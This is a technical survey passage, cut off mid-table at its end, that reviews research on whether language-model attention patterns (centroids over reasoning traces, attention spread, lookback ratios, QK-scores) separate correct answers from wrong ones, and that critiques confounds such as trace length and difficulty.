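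### When the needed tokens are less clear

A list of needed tokens can leave out tokens that matter. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocked the words around a name from attending to it but let the position that writes the answer attend to every part of the name. The models could still retrieve the concept behind the name but had trouble copying the name exactly. The surrounding words needed only one or two layers of attention to the name to store what copying required. A mask that marked only the parts of the name as needed would omit these surrounding words.

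Outside artificial tasks, people have to decide which tokens are needed. For *From Table to Cell*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,600 questions about tables, with human-checked labels for the cells relevant to each question. They tested how well a model's attention ranks relevant cells above irrelevant ones. The AUROC was 0.62 for Qwen3-8B and 0.68 for LLaDA-8B, whose attention has no causal mask. These figures don't measure how well attention predicts correct answers. Reordering a table's rows doesn't change its information, but it shifted Qwen3-8B's AUROC, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

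More attention to an apparently relevant part of the prompt can even go with more errors. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was false. The share of attention on X, averaged over all heads and layers, was higher on average before wrong answers than before right ones in every model, and significantly so in nine. The paper notes that a difference in the length of the claims could produce this result by itself. Another plausible explanation is that a model that attends heavily to X may judge whether X is true, although the right answer depends on what the speaker believes.

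## Do attention patterns over long reasoning traces separate right answers from wrong ones?

Reasoning models write a long trace, sometimes thousands of tokens, and then a short answer. Researchers usually don't know which tokens in the trace are needed, so they have looked at the overall pattern of attention to the trace. They have found that this pattern tends to be more orderly when the answer is right. The difference is large in some results, but few studies compare right and wrong traces of similar length and difficulty.

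### The attention centroid

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In correct solutions, the first words of the answer attended mostly to the beginning of the trace, and later words to later parts. The answer also attended repeatedly to a few important places, such as the plan or the conclusion, much as the receiver heads in *Thought Anchors* concentrate on a few sentences. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "benign self-reading".

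They summarize where each answer token attends with an attention centroid, which is the average position of the trace tokens, weighted by attention:

centroid(i) = P[i, 1] × 1/N + P[i, 2] × 2/N + … + P[i, N] × N/N

N is the number of tokens in the trace, so the last token has position 1. P[i, j] is the attention weight from answer token i to trace token j, divided by the total weight from token i to the trace. The shares therefore sum to 1, but the total is lost, so an answer token with 1% of its attention on the trace counts as much as one with 80%.

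Suppose a trace has four tokens, at positions 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, and the answer has three.

| Answer token | Shares of attention on the four trace tokens | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.425 |
| Second | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.625 |
| Third | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.825 |

For the first answer token, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.425.

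Chen and colleagues then correlate the centroids with the answer tokens' positions (0.33, 0.67 and 1 in this example). They also measure how close the centroids are to these positions by subtracting the root-mean-square difference from 1. The table shows both scores for this example and two other invented answers.

| Movement of attention | Centroids | Correlation | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily forward | 0.425, 0.625, 0.825 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
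| Back and forth | 0.70, 0.40, 0.65 | −0.16 | 0.67 |
| Hardly any | 0.615, 0.625, 0.635 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The correlation doesn't depend on how far the centroid moves, so attention that hardly moves can get a perfect score. The closeness score does depend on that distance. Neither score shows whether attention is concentrated. The second answer token's centroid of 0.625 could also come from even attention across the trace, or from attention split equally between the first and last trace tokens.

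### What the annotators saw

To find out how often the orderly pattern occurs with correct answers, Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge 200 randomly chosen GSM8K solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and then a set of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. They counted a judgment only if all three agreed.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, orderly pattern | 159 | 48 |
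| Correct, no orderly pattern | 12 | 2 |
| Incorrect, orderly pattern | 3 | 4 |
| Incorrect, no orderly pattern | 23 | 46 |
| Annotators disagreed | 3 | 0 |

In the balanced sample, 96% of correct solutions and 8% of incorrect ones had the pattern. Scoring each solution 1 if it had the pattern and 0 if not gives an AUROC of 0.94. In the random sample, excluding the three disputed cases, the AUROC is 0.91. A missing pattern would be a less reliable warning of a wrong answer than these figures suggest, because most answers were right. Of the 35 solutions in the random sample that lacked the pattern, 12 were correct, so about a third of the warnings would have been false alarms.

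Chen and colleagues don't say whether the annotators knew which solutions were correct. The annotators may well have known, because the categories combine correctness with the attention pattern. Judging whether a pattern is orderly is partly subjective, so an annotator who knows that an answer is wrong may be quicker to see disorder in its attention map.

The centroid scores could have avoided this problem, since a program calculates them without using the right answer, but Chen and colleagues don't report how the scores differ between right and wrong answers. They averaged attention maps over 100 correct solutions per model and found a diagonal band in each average, but showed only individual examples of incorrect solutions. The annotations are promising evidence of a difference, but repeating the comparison with annotators who don't know the results, or with the scores alone, would provide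 much more convincing evidence.

### Steering with examples chosen by attention

Chen and colleagues also used the pattern to improve accuracy. Their method builds on activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors while it writes. This fixed vector is the average of the internal vectors from correct solutions minus the average from incorrect ones. Ordinary steering used 700 randomly chosen solutions of each kind. Their version started with 875 of each, ranked them by a quality score based on attention, and kept the 80% of correct solutions with the highest scores and the 80% of incorrect solutions with the lowest.

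The table shows the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the most successful of three steering techniques. SVAMP is another collection of arithmetic word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder, competition-style problems.

| Benchmark | No steering | Ordinary steering | Examples chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.8% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| MATH-500 | 85.6% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| SVAMP | 90.7% | 92.4% | 93.2% |

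The gain of 2.6 percentage points on GSM8K is the largest for any model on these three benchmarks, but most of it comes from ordinary steering, which doesn't use attention. Choosing the examples by attention added 0.9 points, or about 12 of the 1,319 test questions. Across all models, benchmarks and steering techniques, choosing examples this way added 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Even this smaller gain is only indirect evidence about attention. Chen and colleagues used attention weights to choose the examples for the steering vector, but steering changed the model's internal vectors, not its attention weights. They report that steering made the model slightly more confident, but not whether it made the attention more orderly.

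The comparison with ordinary steering also changes several things at once. Half of the quality score depends on other language models' labels of which steps in each trace were correct, so a solution could score well partly because another model approved its steps. Without these labels, accuracy on GSM8K with the simplest steering technique was 87.6%, compared with 88.1% for the full score and 86.7% for ordinary steering, so the geometric scores may be useful on their own. However, Chen and colleagues' version also used separate vectors for the trace and the answer, while ordinary steering used one vector for both. Choosing the examples at random but keeping the separate vectors would show how much the attention scores contributed.

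In another test, they steered the same model only while it wrote the answer, so the trace didn't change. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.8% to 86.6%. This suggests that a few errors arise when the model turns its trace into an answer, but a difference of about ten questions is small when the model's output is partly random.

### Heads that follow the trace

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined attention in three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, smaller models trained on the full R1's output. Writing a reasoning trace raised these models' accuracy on MATH-500 by about 10 percentage points. Averaged over all heads and layers, answer tokens attended substantially to the trace, though less than to the answer itself. The question received relatively little attention, and the first token was an attention sink.

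*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a different balance for the smallest of these models, with 29% of the final answer token's attention on the trace and 71% on the question. These figures come from only 15 problems and cover only these two parts of the text. If Basu and Chakraborty counted the first token as part of the question, the attention sink could account for much of the 71%.

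The ten heads that gave the trace the most attention were mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the Llama-based model. Zhang and colleagues call them reasoning-focus heads. Some heads in early layers also gave the trace a lot of attention, but they spread it almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions. The trace received a large total from them only because it was long.

Zhang and colleagues saw attention in individual reasoning-focus heads move diagonally through the trace as the model wrote its answer. The path often ended near a word such as "wait", where the model had begun to check its work. Some maps had several parallel paths, apparently because the trace contained more than one solution. This resembles the pattern Chen and colleagues described, but Zhang and colleagues did not systematically compare right and wrong answers.

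Attention can follow a wrong trace in an orderly way, as one of Zhang and colleagues' examples of a diagonal path shows. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and answered 6r² − 4r, leaving out the constant term −24.

The researchers traced the mistake to the statement "C is 0" in the trace, where C is the constant term. From that statement, one reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0, which is true but concerns a different term. Averaged over all heads, attention went mostly to nearby words. A single head can therefore help explain a mistake, but here the researchers already knew which statement was wrong.

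Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the trace affects the answer, using activation patching on pairs of short questions. For example, one question asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and its partner asked the same about a hexagon. Replacing the vector at the deciding number in one trace with the corresponding vector from the other trace had an effect of up to about 0.5, where 1 would be a complete switch to the other answer. If the model was equally confident in its two original answers, an effect of 0.5 would leave it undecided between them.

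The effect faded in the middle layers. At about the same depth, patching the vector from which the model predicts the answer began to have an effect. This suggests that information moves from the trace to the answer in these layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. But the experiment changed vectors, not attention weights, so it doesn't show which heads moved the information.

### Attention back to earlier parts of the trace

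Many reasoning models begin their trace by restating the question. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention the whole trace gives to this restatement, using R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the GSM8K test set. The model got 819 answers right and 500 wrong.

| Average attention from the trace | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| To the opening, last layer | 13.69% | 10.41% |
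| To the opening, layers 7–18 | 14.45% | 11.58% |
| To the question, last layer | 5.77% | 5.54% |
| To the question, layers 7–18 | 12.17% | 11.51% |

Attention to the opening separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.72 in early, middle and late layers. Attention to the question had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.63. This comparison covers many more answers than Chen and colleagues' annotations and doesn't depend on human judgment, but the separation is much weaker.

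Trace length could produce a difference of this size. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the trace so far, and the opening has 220 tokens, about the average here. The opening would receive 55% of the attention in a trace of 1,000 tokens but 43% in a trace of 1,500. That is a drop of nearly a quarter, about the same as the measured drop from 13.69% to 10.41%. However, longer traces should also reduce attention to the question, which hardly differed between right and wrong answers. Length is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but Hao and colleagues did not compare traces of equal length.

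The wrong answers in Hao and colleagues' study may also be unusual. Their model solved 62% of the problems, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 85.8% for the same model on the same test. Many of the 500 errors may therefore depend on how Hao and colleagues ran the model.

To test whether returning to the question helps, they also cut failed traces in half and let the model continue, with or without an added phrase about looking back at the question. The phrase raised the share of right answers from 15.9% to 26.2% for this model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B, but made no difference for a version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning training. The phrase came in the middle of the trace, so the result doesn't show that restating the question at the start has the same benefit. Adding the phrase also changed the text, which can affect a model in many ways besides its attention.

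In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison better by using right and wrong traces for the same prompts. They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, calculated for the token the model wrote, then averaged the absolute values over heads and over all pairs of tokens between two reasoning steps.

In early layers, the steps of wrong traces depended mostly on themselves and their immediate neighbours, while the steps of right traces had stronger links to the question and earlier steps. In later layers, the final summary of a wrong trace depended mainly on itself and the last few steps, while the summary of a right trace still depended on several earlier steps. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns in three models with 20 to 32 billion parameters.

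Using the same prompts rules out harder questions as an explanation for the difference. But two traces for the same prompt may differ in length, and averages don't show how many individual traces follow the pattern. Taking absolute values also hides whether a step made the written token more or less likely.

### Shuffled traces

An answer may attend to its reasoning trace because of the trace's content or only because of its position. To separate the two, Basu and Chakraborty measured attention from the final answer token to the trace, then repeated the measurement after shuffling the trace's sentences. The difference shows how much the attention depends on the order of the sentences. For example, for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters on film reviews, the measure was 26% with the real trace and 7% with the shuffled one, a gap of 19 percentage points.

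| Task | Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| School science | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Everyday knowledge | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| School mathematics | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medical questions | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 10.0 | 2.8 |

Basu and Chakraborty interpret gaps of at least 7 points, a threshold they chose after seeing a break in the results, as a sign that a model processes the meaning of its trace. By this standard, the DeepSeek model processes meaning on every task except the medical questions, and Qwen3-0.6B on none. They conclude that the DeepSeek model has the largest gaps, but this is true only of its result on film reviews, and its average is slightly below that of Qwen3-8B. The clearest difference is between the two larger models and the small one, so the cause could be size rather than reasoning training.

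It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Basu and Chakraborty call the measure an "attention drop" but don't define it precisely. The percentages can't simply be the share of attention on the trace, because one of the values for shuffled traces is negative.

A model can have a small gap and still use the content of its trace. Shuffling reorders the sentences but keeps their words, so a head that looks up the number 57 could find it equally well in either version. For example, the small Qwen model had a gap of 0 on school mathematics, yet Basu and Chakraborty report that removing a single step changed its answer 55% of the time. Conversely, a gap might appear only because shuffled text is unusual and the model attends to it differently.

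The gap is even weaker evidence of correctness. Basu and Chakraborty used 50 examples per task and did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A coherent trace with a false premise could produce as large a gap as a sound one, because shuffling would disrupt both.

### Length, difficulty and restated answers

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found on three datasets that wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found that longer traces were less accurate in two reasoning models, with accuracy falling by about 9 percentage points for every additional 512 tokens. But among traces still unfinished after 2,048 tokens, reasoning up to 4,096 tokens raised accuracy by 8.5 points in the smaller model and 20 points in the larger one, so the lower accuracy of long traces doesn't mean that the extra reasoning did harm. A likely explanation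 is that hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers.

The centroid uses relative positions, so doubling a trace's length doesn't automatically shift it. But long traces often contain several attempts at the same problem. If an answer token attends equally to matching steps at positions 0.2 and 0.8, its centroid is 0.5, where there may be nothing relevant. Attention would then look disorderly even though the model had attended to the right step in both places. On MATH-500, where traces are longer, Chen and colleagues found a less regular pattern even in correct solutions. The annotators may therefore have been separating short, tidy traces from long, messy ones, and a word count might separate those equally well.

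Correcting for trace length can reverse a result. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared the difficulty of programming problems with how directly models' internal vectors move during reasoning. The median correlation for six reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. This measure doesn't use attention, but attention scores that depend on trace length could mislead in the same way.

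Length also matters more for some questions than for others. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length had little connection with accuracy on easy questions or the hardest ones. On questions that a model solves only some of the time, accuracy was highest for traces about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. These questions are best for testing attention because the same model produces both right and wrong answers. A careful study would pair right and wrong traces of similar length for each question and compare their centroid scores.

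Another difficulty is that the final written solution may only repeat what the model already worked out in the trace. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the trace came after the model first reached its final answer. Heads that copy the solution step by step would produce a diagonal path whether the solution was right or wrong, as in the algebra example. Zhang and colleagues found little overlap between the reasoning-focus heads and the strongest induction heads, so ordinary induction is probably not the full explanation, but other heads can copy too.

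Attention from the answer could be most useful when the trace is right and the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a problem about how many cubes a boy has after a friend gives him some. The trace alternated between 22 and 35 before ending on 35, the correct total. The answer then returned to the interpretation that leads to 22, and its attention centroid moved back and forth within one part of the trace. Such mismatches were rare, so they can't account for most of the difference the annotators saw.

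These studies also judge reasoning by its final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on valid traces for school mathematics and checked the steps the models wrote. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace.

Most of the comparisons between right and wrong answers come from mathematics, where a trace often follows clear steps to a single result. Xu and colleagues also tested science and programming questions, but Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the orderly pattern they found exists in other fields. Zhang and colleagues saw similar attention on everyday chatbot requests but did not compare good and bad responses. When an answer weighs several considerations, it might be useful for attention to move back and forth through the trace, so the same centroid score could mean something different there.

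## How well do attention features predict correctness on new questions?

The main alternatives to attention features for predicting correctness on new questions are the model's output probabilities and probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors. Output probabilities require no extra computation because the model already produces them. Probes need labelled examples but use more information than attention weights alone provide.

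### Early detectors for facts and documents

The first attention-based detectors were built to catch factual errors, not faulty reasoning. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 models questions such as which year a basketball player was born in, and measured attention to the words that restrict the answer, here the player's name. Answers were correct more often when attention to the name was higher, and a probe using this attention predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence did. But attention to the name also correlated with the player's fame, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. Models know more about famous players, so the attention may simply have reflected how familiar the name was.

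Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, looked for statements that a supplied document does not support. For each head, they compared C, the average weight on a token of the document, with G, the average weight on a token the model had already written:

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

If a head gives half its attention to a document of 100 tokens and half to 50 generated tokens, the average attention per token is 0.005 for the document (C) and 0.01 for the generated tokens (G), so the ratio C / (C + G) is 0.33. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combined the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B. The table compares its AUROC on chunks of eight tokens with that of a probe on the vectors of layer 28.

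| Training data | Test data | Lookback ratios | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Other answers to questions | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Answers to questions | Summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries | Other summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Summaries | Answers to questions | 0.660 | 0.588 |

The hidden-state probe was better on the kind of text it was trained on, but worse on the other kind.

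### The spread of a row of attention

HeadEntropy, introduced by Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, predicts whether a final answer is right from how widely the model spreads its attention. For a row with weights p₁ to p_T, it computes:

spread = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_T²)

The spread is 0 if one token gets all the attention and close to 1 if many tokens share it evenly. Here are three possible rows for the puzzle in which Wren is a sterpus and the right answer is "transparent".

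| Row | transparent | opaque | sterpus | Wren | Sum of squares | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, on the right word | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Sharp, on the wrong word | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Diffuse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

HeadEntropy averages the spread over the tokens of a section of text and then over all heads. It reverses the sign, so sharper attention counts as evidence for a correct answer. The first two rows get the same score, so HeadEntropy cannot detect sharp but misplaced attention like that in AttentionSpan's string reversals. A head that attends to a sink also counts as sharp. The spread is only 0.13 in the earlier example where the first token received 0.93 of the attention.

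### Why sharp attention might go with right answers

The spread measures how easily the weights in a row can change. If a token's logit rises slightly, its weight p grows at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a weight of 0.90 and 0.19 for a weight of 0.25. The rates for all tokens add up to 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, because the weights sum to 1.

Ostmeier and colleagues argue that once a model has learned an association well, further training would hardly change the attention patterns behind it. On this view, an answer is less likely to have a basis in the training data if it relies on patterns that further training would still change. They tested part of this argument on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model. For 1,000 general-knowledge questions, they recorded the spread and the log probability of the correct answer. From one checkpoint to the next,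 the spread fell more on the tenth of questions where the correct answer gained the most log probability than on the middle 80%. The average difference was 0.0035.

This difference is statistically clear (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²) but tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. It also doesn't show that sharp attention is always well learned, because any row with one dominant logit is hard to change, even if the dominant token is wrong. The researchers note that the size of a real training update also depends on the gradient that reaches a head, which they did not measure.

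### Results without training

HeadEntropy was tested with three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B on five datasets: general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA), medical exam questions (MedMCQA), claims to check against evidence (FEVER) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows the average AUROC for HeadEntropy and four other signals that need no training.

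| Signal | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA | FEVER | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Attention score from LLM-Check | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.549 | 0.882 | 0.685 |
| Certainty stated by the model | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
| Token entropy | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
| Average lookback ratio | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.376 | 0.586 |

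LLM-Check is an earlier detector. Its attention score here comes from a single layer about four fifths of the way through the model. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

HeadEntropy has the highest average and ranks first or second on every dataset. On MATH, both HeadEntropy and LLM-Check's attention score do much better than token entropy. Results also depend heavily on the model. The next table compares HeadEntropy with the best of the other untrained signals for each model, averaged over datasets.

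| Model | HeadEntropy | Best other signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | LLM-Check's attention score, 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | Stated certainty, 0.762 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | LLM-Check's attention score, 0.691 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.733 | ICR, 0.773 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.536 | Token entropy, 0.723 |

ICR measures how a model's internal vectors change from layer to layer. It had the highest score on Gemma but scored 0.271 on Qwen3-1.7B, where it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

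HeadEntropy was hardly better than guessing for Llama, the only model that did not write a reasoning trace first. Yet a classifier trained on the spread of each Llama head's attention reached 0.879 on TriviaQA, so the heads contained plenty of information about correctness, but averaging them with a fixed sign lost most of it.

All these results concern final answers. HeadEntropy can be applied to the question, the reasoning trace or the answer, but Ostmeier and colleagues do not report separate results for the trace. Their closest evidence is the scores of 0.80 to 0.82 for the Qwen3 models, which write reasoning traces.

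### Long and unfinished traces

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, so length could explain part of HeadEntropy's success. If one token has a logit of 5 and all others have 0, the spread is 0.64 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.95 in one of 500, even though the gap between the logits is the same.

The lookback ratio's poor result on MATH fits this explanation. G is an average per generated token, so it tends to fall as the trace grows, which raises the ratio. Long wrong solutions would appear to rely more on the question, which would explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

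HeadEntropy's results may also partly reflect unfinished traces. The researchers say they capped generation at 768 tokens and excluded truncated answers only from the training data. A test trace that reached the limit before giving an answer would count as wrong. Qwen3-8B's traces on MedMCQA averaged 505 tokens, and its accuracy was 39%, compared with 50% for Llama, which wrote no trace. Many of Qwen's traces may therefore have been cut off, and a detector could recognize these without detecting any error in reasoning. Comparing HeadEntropy with trace length would help test this, but none of the nine baselines measures length.

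### What training adds

HeadEntropy, a logistic regression on the spread of each head's attention, reached an average AUROC of 0.867 when trained on labelled examples from the same dataset. A hidden-state probe reached 0.868, and one using lookback ratios reached 0.818. On a different dataset, HeadEntropy's AUROC fell to about 0.74, no better than the untrained average.

The results for the transferred hidden-state probe are inconsistent. The main text gives an AUROC of 0.739, which would match untrained HeadEntropy. The appendix gives 0.62, and a drop of 0.299 reported elsewhere would leave about 0.57. The 0.739 may belong to the transferred HeadEntropy classifier, which scored close to that. If so, HeadEntropy clearly beat the hidden-state probe on new kinds of question, as lookback ratios had in the harder version of Chuang and colleagues' test.

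### Attention divergence and the search for a correctness head

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each row of attention is from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = log T − H, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_T log p_T)

The divergence is 0 for the diffuse row in the earlier table and 0.96 for both sharp rows. Van Dijk averaged the divergence over the generated tokens for each head, then trained a logistic regression that gives most heads a weight of 0. The table shows the AUROC on held-out questions from the same dataset.

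| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These results also concern final answers, and van Dijk did not test a trained classifier on a different dataset. On HotpotQA with Mistral, two measures based on output probabilities reached only 0.55 and 0.62, but those figures come from another paper, and neither measure used labelled examples.

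No head was selected on all four datasets. One Mistral head was selected on three, the most of any head. Removing the 50 heads with the largest classifier weights didn't hurt performance on TriviaQA, where the AUROC went from 0.858 to 0.872. Many heads seem to carry overlapping information, so it's unlikely that any of these models has a single head for judging correctness.

The classifier also did not select any one combination of layer and head number in all three model families. This is less surprising because head numbering is arbitrary. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one unsupported token, the correlation between heads with the same number was 0.04.

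One detector gives the same output however the heads in a layer are numbered. It was trained on five models and tested on a sixth, with each of the six held out in turn. Its average AUROC for finding unsupported statements was 0.694, compared with 0.598 for output probabilities and 0.515 for lookback ratios. The detector uses both attention and output probabilities, and it scored 0.656 without the probabilities and 0.645 without attention. Attention therefore added information that the probabilities did not contain, at least for this task, which does not test reasoning.

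### Why the two measures point in opposite directions

Van Dijk found more extreme divergence in wrong answers, which means that attention was sometimes sharper in them. The difference was largest at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of an answer's divergences exceed. This finding conflicts with HeadEntropy, which assumes that wrong answers have more diffuse attention.

Both findings can be true because an average and an extreme can move in opposite directions. In this invented example of one head's divergence at four tokens, the wrong answer has more diffuse attention on average but also the single sharpest row.

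| Answer | Divergence at each token | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.75 | 4 |

Length also affects the two measures differently. A head that always divides its attention equally among four tokens has a spread of 0.75 in any longer text, but its divergence for a text of T tokens is log(T/4), which rises from 3.22 with 100 tokens to 3.91 with 200. In van Dijk's TriviaQA data, the number of generated tokens had an AUROC of 0.36, so preferring shorter answers would have given 0.64. Longer wrong answers could therefore raise the divergence of some heads while making others more diffuse.

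Van Dijk's classifier learns a separate sign for each head, so high divergence can count in favour of an answer in one head and against it in another. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether high or low divergence indicates a correct answer overall. HeadEntropy's untrained score uses the same sign for every head, which worked well for the Qwen3 models but not for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither rule is safe to apply to a new model without testing it. Measuring both quantities on the same answers, matched for length, would show how much of the conflict remains.

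### Choosing answers with queries and keys

Unlike these two measures, the QK-score depends on which token receives the attention. It is the dot product of one token's query and another's key, taken before the model adjusts them for position. It skips the softmax, so other tokens cannot change it the way they can change an attention weight.

In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) answered multiple-choice questions by computing the score between the query at the end of the prompt and the key at the line break after each option, then choosing the option with the highest score. For each dataset, they selected the head with the best accuracy on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, was 64.0% using the best head and 39.2% using the model's output probabilities.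 The difference was much smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (62.5% and 59.1%).

*Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* (Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to PrOntoQA-OOD, the benchmark that includes the Wren question. The prompt gives the premises and a statement such as "Polly is opaque", and the model must judge whether the statement is true. For each answer, "true" and "false", the researchers computed the dot product of the answer's query and the key at the line break after the statement. They chose the best head using 600 labelled questions and tested it on at least 2,700 others. Each cell below gives the accuracy of that head, followed by the accuracy of the output probabilities.

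| Model | One deduction | Five deductions, one rule | Five deductions, mixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 98%, 89% | 91%, 74% | 70%, 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 99%, 98% | 87%, 88% | 71%, 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 100%, 100% | 99%, 98% | 86%, 82% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98%, 99% | 84%, 63% | 71%, 54% |

The best head was usually more accurate than the output probabilities on longer problems, but the researchers used 600 labelled questions to choose the head and none to adjust the output probabilities. Half of the statements are true, so a model that nearly always leans towards one answer scores about 50%, even if it leans less strongly when that answer is wrong. Using the same 600 questions to set a better threshold for the output probabilities might close some of the gap.

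The selected attention heads did not transfer reliably to new sets of questions. Predictions from one head in Qwen2.5 1.5B were right 71% to 80% of the time on another collection of true-or-false puzzles, but 24% to 45% of the time on a third collection with yes-or-no questions. Predictions from a head in the DeepSeek model were right 24% to 34% of the time on the true-or-false puzzles. Reversing them would have raised this to 66% to 76%, so the head did distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, but in the wrong direction. Some labelled examples from the new task would be needed to discover this.

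### Choosing among a model's own solutions

Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues tested QK-scores on written solutions in *Think, Align, Select*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept only the problems where some but not all of the solutions were right. They chose the solution whose last token had the highest QK-score with the end of the problem. On 259 problems from MATH-500, this method chose a right solution 53.8% of the time, compared with 32.0% for choosing the most common answer.

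Choosing among solutions to the same problem is a more demanding test than most, because the problem's difficulty cannot indicate which solution is right. But when the researchers chose the attention head using questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 40.2%. On the exam, the best result was 33.3%, against 31.8% for choosing the most common answer. The comparison puts the most common answer at a disadvantage, because it excludes problems where all eight solutions are right, and choosing the most common answer always succeeds on those. The paper also describes using a threshold to check individual solutions, but does not report how accurate this was.

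The QK-score improved accuracy less on multiple-choice questions when the model wrote out its reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-14B's accuracy without a reasoning trace was 45.0% with the QK-score and 15.4% with its normal output. With a trace, accuracy was 42.3% with the QK-score and 44.0% with the normal output. The score may therefore be most useful when a model has the information to choose an answer but doesn't use it in its output.

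### Predicting success before the reasoning starts

A high AUROC can also come from recognizing hard questions. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, using the model's internal vectors before it had written anything. They compared the probes with BERT, which was given only the text. Half of the solutions in each dataset were right, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of the predictions for Llama 3.1 8B.

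| Problems | BERT, before the trace | Probe, before the trace | Probe, after the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
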